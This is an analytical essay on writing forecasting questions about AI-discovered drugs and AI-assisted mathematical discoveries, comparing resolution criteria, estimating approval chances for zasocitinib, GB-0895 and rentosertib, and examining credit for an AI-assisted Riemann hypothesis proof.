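Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* counts approvals through the end of 2030. For a drug to count, AI must have had "causal influence on generating the final molecular structure", and "post-hoc optimization or analysis" isn't enough. AI must also have carried out a significant part of the discovery or design. A scientific paper, an official press release or a document submitted to the FDA must state this explicitly.

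In the question's examples, a drug counts if it is a new compound from a generative model or a molecule designed by a deep learning system that works from protein structures. It doesn't count if AI found only its target, or if it came from an existing chemical library and AI played no generative role. New uses of approved drugs and emergency authorizations don't add to the total.

This is easier to apply than LEAP's definition, because a resolver can look for a documented step and doesn't have to imagine what would have happened without recent AI. But it excludes drugs for which AI found only the biological target, even though finding the target may be the more important discovery. Suppose AI identified the protein that drives Alzheimer's disease, and chemists then made a drug against it by ordinary methods. That drug wouldn't count, but a slightly improved version of an existing allergy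 pill would if AI had generated its structure.

"Optimization" could also cause a dispute. Engineers usually optimize an antibody by changing its amino acid sequence, and so its structure. "Post-hoc" suggests that the author meant to exclude work done after the structure was settled, but a resolver could read the phrase as excluding GB-0895.

The market's expected total of 16 drugs gives a misleading picture of what traders thought, and the most likely range, one to five, is a much better guide. Traders gave that range a 47% chance and gave no approvals a 21% chance. The expected total is much higher because they also gave a 5% chance to each of four larger ranges, the highest of which was more than 100 drugs. If "more than 100" means about 150, the two highest ranges contribute about 70% of the expected total. Yet the FDA approved only 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. At that rate, more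 than 100 AI-generated drugs would be about half of everything the agency approved from 2027 to 2030, and nearly all of them would have to be in human trials already.

### Counting by company

A third approach classifies drugs by the company developing them instead of judging each drug. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, an article for BCG by Meier, Markey and van Langen, analyzes the drugs under development at "AI-native" biotech companies. Similarly, another of Roche's questions on Good Judgment Open names "AI-driven" companies and counts their applications to start human trials of new drugs, including those they make with a partner.

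Counting by company is quick, because a resolver needs only a list of firms and their announcements. But it relies on a firm's reputation rather than on how the drug was discovered. It includes a drug that an AI company bought after chemists found it by traditional means, and leaves out one that a large drug company designed entirely with AI. Such omissions will become more common as large companies adopt the same tools. By the 2030s, the count could fall even as the use of AI rose, because larger firms had bought the AI-native ones.

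Totals based on different definitions are also hard to compare. A 2022 study cited in LEAP's background material found 15 products from AI programs in clinical trials, and BCG found 67 in December 2023. Some of that increase is surely real, but measuring how much requires applying one definition to both years.

These counts are also easy to misread. The 2022 study found about 160 AI drug discovery programs, of which 15, or about 9%, had products in trials. One LEAP panelist started from a "base rate" that 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered, and concluded that slightly more than 9% of new approvals would be AI-discovered ten years later. The panelist seems to have confused the share of AI programs that had reached trials with AI's share of all drugs in trials. According to IntuitionLabs, a 2024 analysis put AI's share of drugs in clinical development at about 1%, or 67 of 6,147.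 If the panelist did make this mistake, the base rate was about nine times too high.

### The four drugs under each definition

The last column below uses a loose definition, under which a drug counts if AI substantially helped find its target, molecule or use.

| Drug | LEAP: needed post-2022 AI | Manifold: AI shaped the molecule | By company: an AI-native firm developed it | Loose: AI helped find target, molecule or use |
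|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | No; Nimbus identified it in 2020 | Doubtful; the discovery paper credits physics | Doubtful; Nimbus is a borderline case, and Takeda now owns the drug | Arguable |
| Rentosertib | Probably not; the molecule dates from 2021 or earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GB-0895 | Doubtful | Yes, if the optimization changed the antibody itself | Yes | Yes, for the molecule |
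| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | No; the suggestion came in 2020 | No; the molecule already existed | No; it belongs to Eli Lilly | Yes, for the use |

None of the four clearly passes LEAP's test. GB-0895 may have been designed too early. It entered Phase 3 around January 2026, and a drug reaching Phase 3 then at the average pace would have started Phase 1 in early 2020. Generate may have moved much faster, but it might still have used methods that existed before 2023. Rentosertib could pass if the experts took a generous view of which AI capabilities counted as post-2022, though crediting a 2021 molecule to later technology would be odd.

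Baricitinib also fails LEAP's test because the question relies on the FDA's list of novel drugs, which doesn't include new uses for old drugs. A milestone that covers new uses would need to draw on the FDA's records of changes to existing approvals. Under the loose definition, though, a question about whether the FDA will ever approve an AI-discovered drug could have resolved yes in 2022, long before anything like powerful AI existed.

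### What zasocitinib could do to the count

The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the agency approves the drug, many news reports will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. BioSpace, a trade news outlet, already describes the pill as "designed with AI". Readers might reasonably conclude that a milestone had been met, while LEAP's resolver might not count the drug because the compound dates from 2020.

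The decision would greatly affect LEAP's answer for 2027. The sales figures that Murphy and colleagues gave the panel imply that an average new drug earns about $230 million in its first year and $470 million in its second. With about 50 approvals a year, the drugs approved in 2026 and 2027 would earn very roughly $23 billion in 2027. Takeda expects zasocitinib's sales to peak at $3–6 billion a year, and a typical drug earns 20% of its peak in its first year. Nine months on the market might therefore bring in $450–900 million, or about 2–4% of the total. The median expert forecast was 1.6%. Zasocitinib alone could push the answer past that forecast if it counts, and the answer may well be zero if it doesn't.

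LEAP's procedure could lead staff to count zasocitinib by mistake. Staff look for mentions of AI in the account given by the company that proposed the drug, in this case Takeda. A Takeda representative named Heap told Dermatology Times that the drug binds strongly to its target, as expected from its "AI design features". A staff member who relied on such statements and forgot to check the date could count the drug as discovered by AI.

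Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, describes it differently. Its head of research and development, Peter Tummino, has rejected the description "first AI-approved drug", AIAIAI.FYI reports. He said that because the compound dates from 2020, this is "not the term I would use". Tummino co-wrote the discovery paper, so he knows the work well, and it is unusual for a company to turn down flattering publicity. These seem good reasons to give more weight to the discoverer's account than the owner's, especially when they conflict.

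Tummino's objection is mainly about what people now understand by "AI". In 2020 few people would have taken it to include physics simulation combined with a modest amount of machine learning. Since then, the public has come to associate the term with systems that write, reason and act on their own. Calling zasocitinib an AI drug in 2027 would suggest that such systems had produced it.

### The case for a looser label

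There are still good arguments for counting drugs like zasocitinib. Nimbus's software helped its chemists choose among more than 13,000 compounds, far more than they could easily have made and tested. The drug's benefit to a patient with psoriasis is the same whether the software learned from data or solved equations. Many modern programs also do both, so a rule that separates physics from AI will produce some arbitrary results. For example, a program may run a slow simulation on a few hundred molecules, then train a model on the results to predict the rest.

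A loose definition also fits Amodei's argument better in one respect, because his "virtual biologist" would take part in all of the work, and new targets might matter more than new molecules. A count that ignores targets, as Manifold's does, would miss some of the discoveries he cares about most.

A loose definition stops being informative once everyone uses AI. Many LEAP panelists with high forecasts expected AI to be a standard tool of drug discovery by 2040. Nearly every new drug would then qualify, just as nearly every drug today involves a computer. If the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2040 and all of them counted as AI-discovered, the AI-discovered share would have risen from about zero to 100%, but the number of new drugs would be the same as in 2024.

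A question about the compression claim should therefore cover both total approvals and the number of approved drugs that AI discovered. If approvals rose from 50 a year to 500 and AI discovered most of the additional drugs, that would be strong evidence for a speed-up, although some of the drugs might offer little benefit over older ones. If AI discovered a large share of the drugs but total approvals stayed flat, that would be evidence against a speed-up, unless the new drugs were much better than the old ones.

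### A definition to put in the criteria

A workable definition can combine the best parts of existing ones. It can record whether AI helped find the target, the molecule or the use, so that people who prefer a strict definition can count only the molecules and everyone else can count all three. It can also require a document from before the approval that shows AI's role, which stops companies from relabeling a drug as discovered by AI once it has succeeded. This will miss some drugs whose makers keep their methods secret, because a resolver can only count what has been disclosed.

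The date in the clause should depend on the question's purpose. LEAP's cutoff of 2022 suits a question about the recent wave of AI. A test of Amodei's prediction should use the start date as its cutoff, because a drug found in 2023 can't be a product of powerful AI that arrived in 2028. A question about any use of AI, however early, can omit the date.

If no date were set, rentosertib would count for its target and its molecule, and baricitinib for its use. GB-0895 would count for its molecule if a paper or patent supported Generate's description. Zasocitinib would probably not count unless a document from before its approval showed that machine learning, and not only simulation, had made the difference.

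A drug counts as AI-discovered if it meets four conditions. First, a model trained on data proposed or selected the drug's target, its molecular structure or the use for which the FDA approved it. Simulation based only on physical equations does not count, and neither does AI that only helped to plan or run trials. Second, a scientific paper, patent or regulatory filing published before the approval describes what the model did. If the discoverer and the current owner disagree, the resolver uses the discoverer's account. Third, the model did this work on or after [date]. Fourth, without the model, researchers would probably have missed the target, structure or use, or found it at least two years later. If anyone disputes this, five outside experts with no financial interest in the drug decide by majority vote. The resolver records separately whether AI found the target, the structure or the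 use. A close copy of an AI-discovered drug does not count as another one.

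## Choosing the event and the deadline for drug milestones

After defining "AI-discovered", a writer still has to choose an event, such as a first human trial or an approval, and a deadline. In mid-December 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 74% chance that AI-developed molecules would be the dominant source of new intellectual property in the drug industry by September 2029. They gave only a 9% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-designed drug by the end of that month. Both forecasts concern AI's success at finding drugs, but a company can patent a molecule many years before anyone knows whether it works.

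The table lists the main events a question can use, from early to late.

| Event | What it shows | How the public finds out | Average time since human trials began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start human trials | The drug looked safe enough in the laboratory and in animals to try in people | The company announces it, if it chooses to | None |
| Phase 1 completed | People can take the drug without serious harm | Company announcement, sometimes a trial registry | 2.3 years |
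| Success in Phase 2 | There are signs that it works | Registry, company announcement, often a paper | 5.9 years |
| Success in Phase 3 | There is good evidence that it works | Registry, company announcement, usually a paper | 9.2 years |
| Approval | A regulator has judged that the benefits outweigh the risks | The regulator's public list | 10.5 years |
| Share of sales | Doctors prescribe it and someone pays for it | Company financial reports | Up to about 12.5 years |

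On average, drugs spent 2.3 years in Phase 1, 3.6 in Phase 2 and 3.3 in Phase 3, then waited 1.3 years for approval. These averages come from background material that Murphy and colleagues gave LEAP's panelists, which draws on 6,151 cases between 2011 and 2020 in which a drug moved on to the next stage. The full lag from discovery to approval is longer, because these times leave out the laboratory and animal tests.

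If the early work takes five years and the rest takes 10.5, doing the early work ten times as fast shortens the whole path only from 15.5 years to 11.

### Permission to start human trials

An application to begin human trials is the earliest of these events that involves a regulator. In February 2026, Roche asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open (2026) how many of four AI-driven companies would announce such an application for a new drug between 9 February and 29 May. The companies were Absci, Insilico Medicine, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion.

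The criteria handle several practical problems well. The filing can be in the United States, China, Hong Kong or Australia, and the type of application that counts is specified for each place. A filing with a partner counts, but a second filing for the same drug doesn't, so a company can't qualify by taking an old candidate to a new country. Because regulators generally keep US applications confidential, the question depends on what companies announce, so an unannounced filing would not count.

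Soon after the question opened, forecasters gave a 35% chance that none of the four companies would announce a filing, 50% that one would, 12% that two would and 3% that three would, for an average of about 0.8 companies. The question is a poor measure of output because it counts companies rather than drugs. Insilico would add one to the total whether it filed for one drug or ten, and the total could not exceed four even if AI multiplied the number of new candidates tenfold.

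A count of drugs would fix that but would be easy to inflate. *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Chung, 2026) reports that Insilico had 31 candidates at the stage before human trials by July 2026. A company with that many candidates could raise its count by filing for weaker ones. Filings are a useful early sign that AI is producing more candidates, but they contain almost no information about whether the candidates are any good.

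Other questions are about whether the rules for starting trials will change. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* (2025) asked whether, by the end of 2035, the FDA would let a new drug into human trials based on computer studies alone. Companies currently have to test a drug in cells, animals or both before giving it to people. Forecasters put the chance of a yes at 9%.

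The question would resolve yes if the FDA announced that it had approved such an application, or if it changed its rules to allow them, even if no company ever used the new rules. A drug that AI had designed from scratch would not count if its maker had tested it on even a single dish of cells. So the question is about how far regulators will trust simulations, which matters to Amodei's argument because he hopes that simulations will replace some slow experiments.

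The 9% forecast deserves little weight. RAND kept the question open for less than three weeks and never planned to score it, so forecasters had no reward for accuracy. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with a Manifold market from the same month, where traders gave a 29% chance that a drug would be approved by 2034 without any human trials. A regulator could in principle skip human trials while still requiring animal ones, but that seems a much bigger step than skipping animal trials.

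### What Phase 1 and Phase 2 can show

AI-discovered drugs have done unusually well in Phase 1. In 2024, Meier and colleagues analyzed the drugs of AI-native companies and found that 80–90% succeeded in Phase 1. LEAP's background material puts the historical average between 40% and 65%, depending on the source. But in Phase 2, only about 40% of the AI-discovered drugs succeeded, about the same as for other drugs.

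Only 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1, so chance alone could move the success rate by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The Phase 1 result still probably reflects a real advantage. The Phase 2 figure is much less certain, and Meier and colleagues warn about its small sample size. If ten drugs had finished Phase 2, for example, a 40% success rate would mean four successes, and two more would have raised it to 60%.

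Later reporting describes a similar pattern. In July, Bilodeau (2026) wrote in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI drugs tended to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but that the advantage might not last in later trials.

A plausible reason for the difference is that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 also tests the biological idea behind it. Phase 1 checks whether the body absorbs the molecule and whether it harms healthy organs. Chemists have plenty of data on these properties, so a model can learn to design molecules that do well on both. In Phase 2, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if blocking its target protein doesn't help patients. AI has so far shown more skill at designing molecules than at working out which proteins to target.

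Suppose that AI-discovered drugs keep an 85% success rate in Phase 1 and then succeed as often as other drugs, with rates of 40% in Phase 2 and the historical 58% in Phase 3. About 20% would get through all three phases (0.85 × 0.40 × 0.58), compared with 13% if the Phase 1 rate were 55%. Companies would get about 50% more drugs from the same number of candidates, which would be valuable but far less than a tenfold increase.

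A milestone based on completed Phase 1 trials would therefore mostly record something AI can already do. During 2025, traders on Manifold raised from 20% to 68% the chance that a drug designed with help from a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, would pass Phase 1 by the end of the year. Completing a trial is also a weaker test than passing it. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but Bilodeau reports that the drug failed to move beyond an early trial. If a company finishes a trial and then abandons the drug, a question about completed trials could still resolve yes.

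A higher Phase 2 success rate would be better evidence that AI understands disease. The question could be whether at least 60% of AI-discovered drugs that finish Phase 2 between 2030 and 2035 succeed, with a minimum of 50 drugs. If the true rate were still 40%, a group of 50 or more drugs would very rarely reach 60% by luck. The resolver would need the full list of drugs in advance, because companies publicize successes and can drop failures quietly.

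### Whether rentosertib passed Phase 2

"Success" needs a definition too, as rentosertib shows. Insilico tested this drug for a lung-scarring disease in a Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The trial measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest daily dose, 60 mg, and fallen by an average of 20.3 mL in patients on a placebo, a difference of about 119 mL. Levels of several proteins linked to scarring also fell, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a scientific review.

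This result is promising because existing drugs for the disease slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it. However, Insilico divided the 71 patients among a placebo and at least two doses, so the groups averaged fewer than 25 people. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients typically survive for two to four years after diagnosis.

Chung reports that rentosertib's Phase 2 trial met its primary objectives, which concerned safety and whether patients could tolerate the drug. The trial would therefore satisfy a milestone that required only meeting the primary objective. A milestone meant to test whether AI-discovered drugs work should require proof of benefit on the trial's main measure. This trial would not satisfy that requirement, because its main measure wasn't about benefit.

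Even the start of a trial can have two dates. Chung reported in early July 2026 that Insilico had initiated Phase 3. In its own release, Insilico Medicine (2026), the company announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient. A question with a 31 August deadline would resolve yes based on the July report and no based on the September announcement. The first dose is the better event to use because it shows that a patient has received the drug, not just that paperwork has been done.

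### The drugs closest to approval

In late 2026 the leading candidates were at these stages:

| Drug | Stage | Main results so far | Next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Under review by the FDA and Europe's regulator | Two large trials: 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (severe asthma) | Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people | None yet from Phase 3 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
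| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | Phase 3 in China, planned for about 320 people | The Phase 2a gap of about 119 mL | Main results around October 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the strongest evidence by far. Takeda also tested it against deucravacitinib, a psoriasis pill already on sale that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on the older drug (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). Nearly 3,000 patients took part in the Phase 3 program, according to pharmaphorum. If the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, that will be about seven years after the compound was identified. This is faster than usual, but whether AI discovered the drug is still disputed.

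Rentosertib is a better test of how much time AI saves. Discovery took only about 18 months, according to the paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. But Insilico didn't dose the first Phase 3 patient until September 2026, more than five and a half years after it announced the candidate. The average drug takes 5.9 years to get through Phases 1 and 2. Rentosertib was somewhat faster, since its five and a half years also included the safety tests before Phase 1, but the saving was much smaller than in discovery.

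According to the trade magazine RT, the Phase 3 trial will compare a daily dose with a placebo for a year, and its main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity. This design properly tests whether the drug benefits patients. All 47 centers are in China, which affects where the drug could first win approval.

Besides the drugs still in trials, AIAIAI.FYI notes one early AI candidate that ended in Phase 1 and another that failed in Phase 2a. Such failures are normal in drug development, and we can learn little about AI from a few of them. But they show why a milestone should never use entry into trials as a sign that a drug works.

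### Approval, and what it might come to mean

Traders on Manifold bet on whether, by the end of 2025, the FDA would approve a drug for which "non-human agents" had done a significant portion of the design. New uses for old drugs didn't count. Traders put the chance at 30% in January 2025 and 9% in mid-December. By the deadline, the FDA had approved no drug that clearly qualified, so the correct answer was no.

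The 30% probability was too high even on the information available in January. Drugs take an average of 1.3 years to go from the end of Phase 3 to approval, so a typical drug would have had to finish Phase 3 by late 2024 to win approval in 2025. The most advanced candidate, zasocitinib, didn't reach FDA review until 2026. Anyone could have searched for a company that had announced an application for an AI-designed drug. By mid-December, only a drug already near the end of its review could have made the deadline, so 9% was too high as well, though some of that 9% may have reflected doubt about how Manifold would interpret "a significant portion" of the design.

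For questions with short deadlines, then, a forecaster can begin with a list of the drugs under review. For longer ones, the standard for approval could change. In an August 2026 opinion piece for the Petrie-Flom Center, *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, a law professor and a developer of biological drugs expect companies to push for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional trial of whether the drug works. They think this is reasonable for near copies of existing biological drugs, where laboratory comparisons can settle most doubts. They argue that a real trial is necessary for a new Alzheimer's drug aimed at a protein that nobody has tested as a target in people.

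Drug approvals could rise because the FDA accepted weaker evidence for new kinds of drugs, without any improvement in medicine, or because it found better ways to judge evidence and patients got good drugs sooner. A count of approvals can't distinguish these cases. One solution is to require a minimum benefit. In January 2025, Manifold traders gave even odds that by 2035 the FDA would approve a drug that slows the yearly progression of Alzheimer's disease by at least half. This kind of question is harder to resolve than one about approval alone, because someone has to read the trial results, but a yes would be much stronger evidence of medical progress.

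### Share of sales

LEAP's question measures success by sales. The experts' median forecasts were 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040, but for 2040 a quarter of the experts expected less than 10% and another quarter expected more than half.

Sales are a useful measure because a useless drug usually won't earn much for long. But they also depend on price, marketing and how many people have the disease. A pill for psoriasis can outsell a cure for a rare childhood disorder many times over, although the cure would be the greater medical achievement. Sales are also very uneven. In the background material, the median drug's revenue in its third year is $260 million, but the average is $600 million because of a few big sellers. One big seller could therefore change the result more than ten ordinary drugs.

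Under LEAP's two-year rule, the 2027 answer covers approvals from 2026 and 2027, and the 2030 answer covers approvals from 2029 and 2030, so a drug approved in 2028 counts toward neither. If AI discovered the best-selling drug in history and the FDA approved it in June 2028, its own sales would not count toward any of LEAP's three answers. Zasocitinib, if approved in March 2027 and counted as AI-discovered, would raise the 2027 figure but would not count toward the 2030 one.

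Recently approved drugs earn about $23 billion a year, by the rough arithmetic used earlier for 2027, so 5% would be about $1.15 billion. That would take two or three average AI-discovered drugs approved in 2029, each earning about $470 million in its second year. Neither GB-0895 nor rentosertib looks likely to win US approval in 2029. If GB-0895 reached the market in the middle of 2030, it might earn about $100 million by December, or about half a percent of the total. The median forecast for 2030 looks too high, unless LEAP's staff apply a loose definition or a drug that few people are watching moves very fast.

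The 2040 forecast concerns drugs discovered much earlier. At the average pace, a drug approved in 2039 or 2040 would enter Phase 1 between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so researchers would have to find it by about 2028 or 2029. Experts who expect powerful AI to arrive in the 2030s and transform drug discovery could therefore still forecast a low share for 2040. This timing and the panelists' different definitions might explain some of the disagreement.

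### Deadlines that leave time for trials

To test Amodei's claim, a deadline has to come late enough for a drug discovered after the start date to reach the chosen event. Suppose again that powerful AI arrives on 1 January 2028 and takes 18 months to produce a candidate, as Insilico did. Allow another year for safety tests, and then let the trials take their average time. The events would fall as follows:

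- Human trials begin in mid-2030.
- Phase 1 ends in late 2032.
- Phase 2 succeeds in mid-2036.
- Phase 3 succeeds in late 2039.
- The FDA approves the drug around the end of 2040.

The earlier timetable for the same start date put approval in January 2037 because it used a shorter average for total development time. With LEAP's 10.5 years, approval comes about three years after the ten-year window closes. An average drug could then get as far as the end of Phase 1 within five years and success in Phase 2 within ten.

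A set of questions could therefore count filings after three years, check the Phase 2 success rate after nine, and count approvals at the end of the ten-year window. Approvals are still worth asking about because Amodei predicts that trials will speed up too. A "no" on approvals would mean that trials had not sped up enough, even if discovery had. Someone who asked only about approvals couldn't tell which part of the prediction had failed.

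Every drug that could plausibly win approval before about 2031 was already in trials in 2026. If an approval question has a deadline before then, a "yes" would be evidence of what the AI of the early 2020s could do, rather than later AI.

### The chance of a strict approval by the end of 2030

The answer to a question of this kind depends heavily on the wording. For example, if the question is whether, by 31 December 2030, the FDA will approve a drug whose molecular structure came from AI, zasocitinib doesn't count.

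A drug takes an average of 4.6 years to go from the start of Phase 3 to approval. At that pace, one that entered Phase 3 in December 2026 would be approved in mid-2031, after the deadline, so the main candidates are the two drugs already in Phase 3. At the same pace, GB-0895, which started in January 2026, would be approved around August 2030. Rentosertib, which started in September, would miss the deadline by about four months.

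The base rate for success in Phase 3 is 58%, but 70% seems fair for **GB-0895** because an approved asthma drug already blocks the same protein. The chance of FDA approval is then 90%, assuming that the agency approves nine out of ten applications. Generate Biomedicines expects to finish enrolling patients only in the first half of 2028, and a delay of several months could push approval into 2031, so the estimate uses a 50% chance of being on time. There is also perhaps a 50% chance that a resolver would accept "optimized using AI" as meaning that the structure came from AI. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 16%.

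The FDA would have to approve rentosertib within about 14 months of the main results, based on a trial carried out entirely in China. A second trial elsewhere would take too long. Approval in time is possible but unlikely, with an estimated probability of 1%.

Some cancer drugs win approval without a full Phase 3 trial, and a company may have a qualifying drug that has attracted little attention. A rough guess for these and all other remaining possibilities is 10%.

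If these are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.84 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of at least one approval. Manifold's traders gave a 79% chance that the FDA would approve at least one AI-generated drug by the end of 2030, under a similar definition. They may have been counting on drugs like zasocitinib, or they may have been too optimistic.

If approval in China also counts, rentosertib becomes a serious candidate. Its chance in Phase 3 should be lower than the base rate, perhaps 40%, because the evidence so far comes from 71 patients and, according to the paper on its discovery, earlier targets for this disease failed to produce effective treatments. The chance at review is again nine in ten, and timing becomes the main difficulty. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the registry lists October 2029 for the main results, while a lead investigator expects approval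 three to four years after the start of Phase 3, if all goes well. That means between September 2029 and September 2030, and the early part of that range falls before the results. A 50% chance of making the deadline seems reasonable. Multiplying the three chances gives rentosertib an 18% chance of approval by the deadline, which raises the overall chance from 25% to 38%.

The effect is much larger under the strictest definition, which requires AI to have found the target as well as the molecule. GB-0895 then drops out, because its target was already known. Rentosertib remains. If the allowance for other drugs falls to 3%, the estimates are:

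| What AI must have done | Approval by the FDA | Approval by the FDA or China's regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to choose the molecule, so zasocitinib counts | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Produced the molecular structure | 25% | 38% |
| Found the target and produced the structure | 4% | 20% |

These figures are rough, and the base rates behind them are uncertain. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the FDA's guide for patients, only 25–30% of drugs move on from Phase 3, about half of LEAP's 58%. Using the FDA figure would roughly halve the contributions of GB-0895 and rentosertib. The table's rows would keep the same ranking, and adding one country would still make a yes about five times as likely under the strictest definition.

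Unless the question is specifically about American patients, there is a good case for counting approvals in China, because Amodei's claim is about medicine in general and a drug that works in one country also works in another. But the writer should then name every regulator that counts and specify whether a conditional approval, which a regulator can withdraw if later evidence doesn't support the drug, is enough. Otherwise, forecasters may interpret "approved" differently.

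## Writing questions about discoveries made by AI

Approvals come so late that a question writer may prefer to ask about the discovery itself. Amodei's argument also starts with discoveries, since he expects a tenfold rise in ones like CRISPR to drive most other progress. But no agency keeps a list of important discoveries, so a resolver has to judge whether the result is real and important, and whether AI made the discovery.

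### Tests for importance and for credit

| Test | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: a major prize | Specialists think the work matters | Often comes decades later |
| Importance: publication in a leading journal | Referees found the work sound and interesting | Referees rarely repeat the experiments |
| Importance: replication | The result is real | A real result can be trivial |
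| Importance: a vote of specialists | Current opinion in the field | Depends on who votes |
| Credit: authorship | Who claims the work | Many journals don't accept AI as an author |
| Credit: the discoverers' testimony | What the AI did and what people did | The discoverers may work for the AI's maker |
| Credit: "could not have been produced without the AI" | Whether the AI made a difference | Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |

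A result can pass a test for importance before anyone has settled whether AI or people deserve the credit. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The prize showed that the work mattered, but it went to two people for building an AI system. A loosely worded question about "a Nobel Prize for an AI discovery" might have resolved yes when the prize was announced.

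An AI's authorship of a paper is quick to check but also easy to arrange. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is the named author of a 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function. A note in the paper credits Claude with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two Anthropic mathematicians studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended byproduct of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The note is much more useful to a resolver than the author's name, although Anthropic sells Claude and had an obvious interest in how the note divided the credit.

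Questions about AI discoveries are hardest to write when people and AI work together. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, used to mark a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as solved by humans. In September 2026 Epoch added a "human + AI" label, because people had solved several problems by directing an AI step by step and would probably not have solved them without it.

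### LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP asks the most carefully worded question of this kind, which is whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Their importance is therefore settled in advance, so the resolver only has to establish that someone has solved one and that AI deserves credit.

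For the first, Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from Clay that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. Without such reports, the question resolves no. For the second, a majority of five mathematicians who specialize in the problem's field must vote for a single statement that the AI's contribution is original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

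Each condition excludes something a looser question would count. An AI that only tidied the notation would fail the importance condition, and one that carried out a long but routine calculation might fail the originality condition. The last condition excludes help that only saved a mathematician time.

However, a single vote on all three conditions can fail even when most of the panel accepts each one. Suppose four of the five specialists accept each condition, but a different specialist objects each time. Only two accept the whole statement, so the answer is no. Three separate votes would avoid this and would also show where the panel disagreed.

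In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that the question would resolve yes by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The criteria got their first serious test much sooner than most of the experts expected.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he steered the work toward a combination of two ideas, one of them already new, that he had seen work in a simpler setting. He says he then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

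He gives one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for mathematical objects called function fields. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity by applying an operation called the theta lift many times in a chain. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X steps for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

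His timeline of advances, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, begins with a result that OpenAI announced, so a rival company's work is also part of the proof's history. This matters for a question about whether Claude made the discovery, but not for one about "AI" in general.

The proof's steps were easy to check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that by the day after the announcement, independent mathematicians had run the 17 million lines of Lean code through several proof-checking programs and found every step valid. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people must still check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about.

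Mathematicians lack a readable version of the argument. Alpöge tried to produce one, but the result ran to 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

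### The proof under Clay's rules

Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) normally requires a prizewinning solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians, before Clay decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. Clay can relax the requirements for the publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, but there is no similar exception to the two-year wait.

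A prize by LEAP's first date, the end of 2027, would have required publication by the end of 2025, almost a year before the proof existed. A prize by the end of 2030 would require publication by the end of 2028, and even that would leave the committee no time to work. The only precedent took eight years: Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and Clay awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026).

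LEAP requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, but not the award of a prize. Clay's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof a moment of enormous historic significance. It also said that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous, and defended the "unhurried" pace of Clay's evaluation. A lenient resolver could take this as a report that a solution has been found, though a strict one could answer that Clay reported an announcement and has yet to accept a solution.

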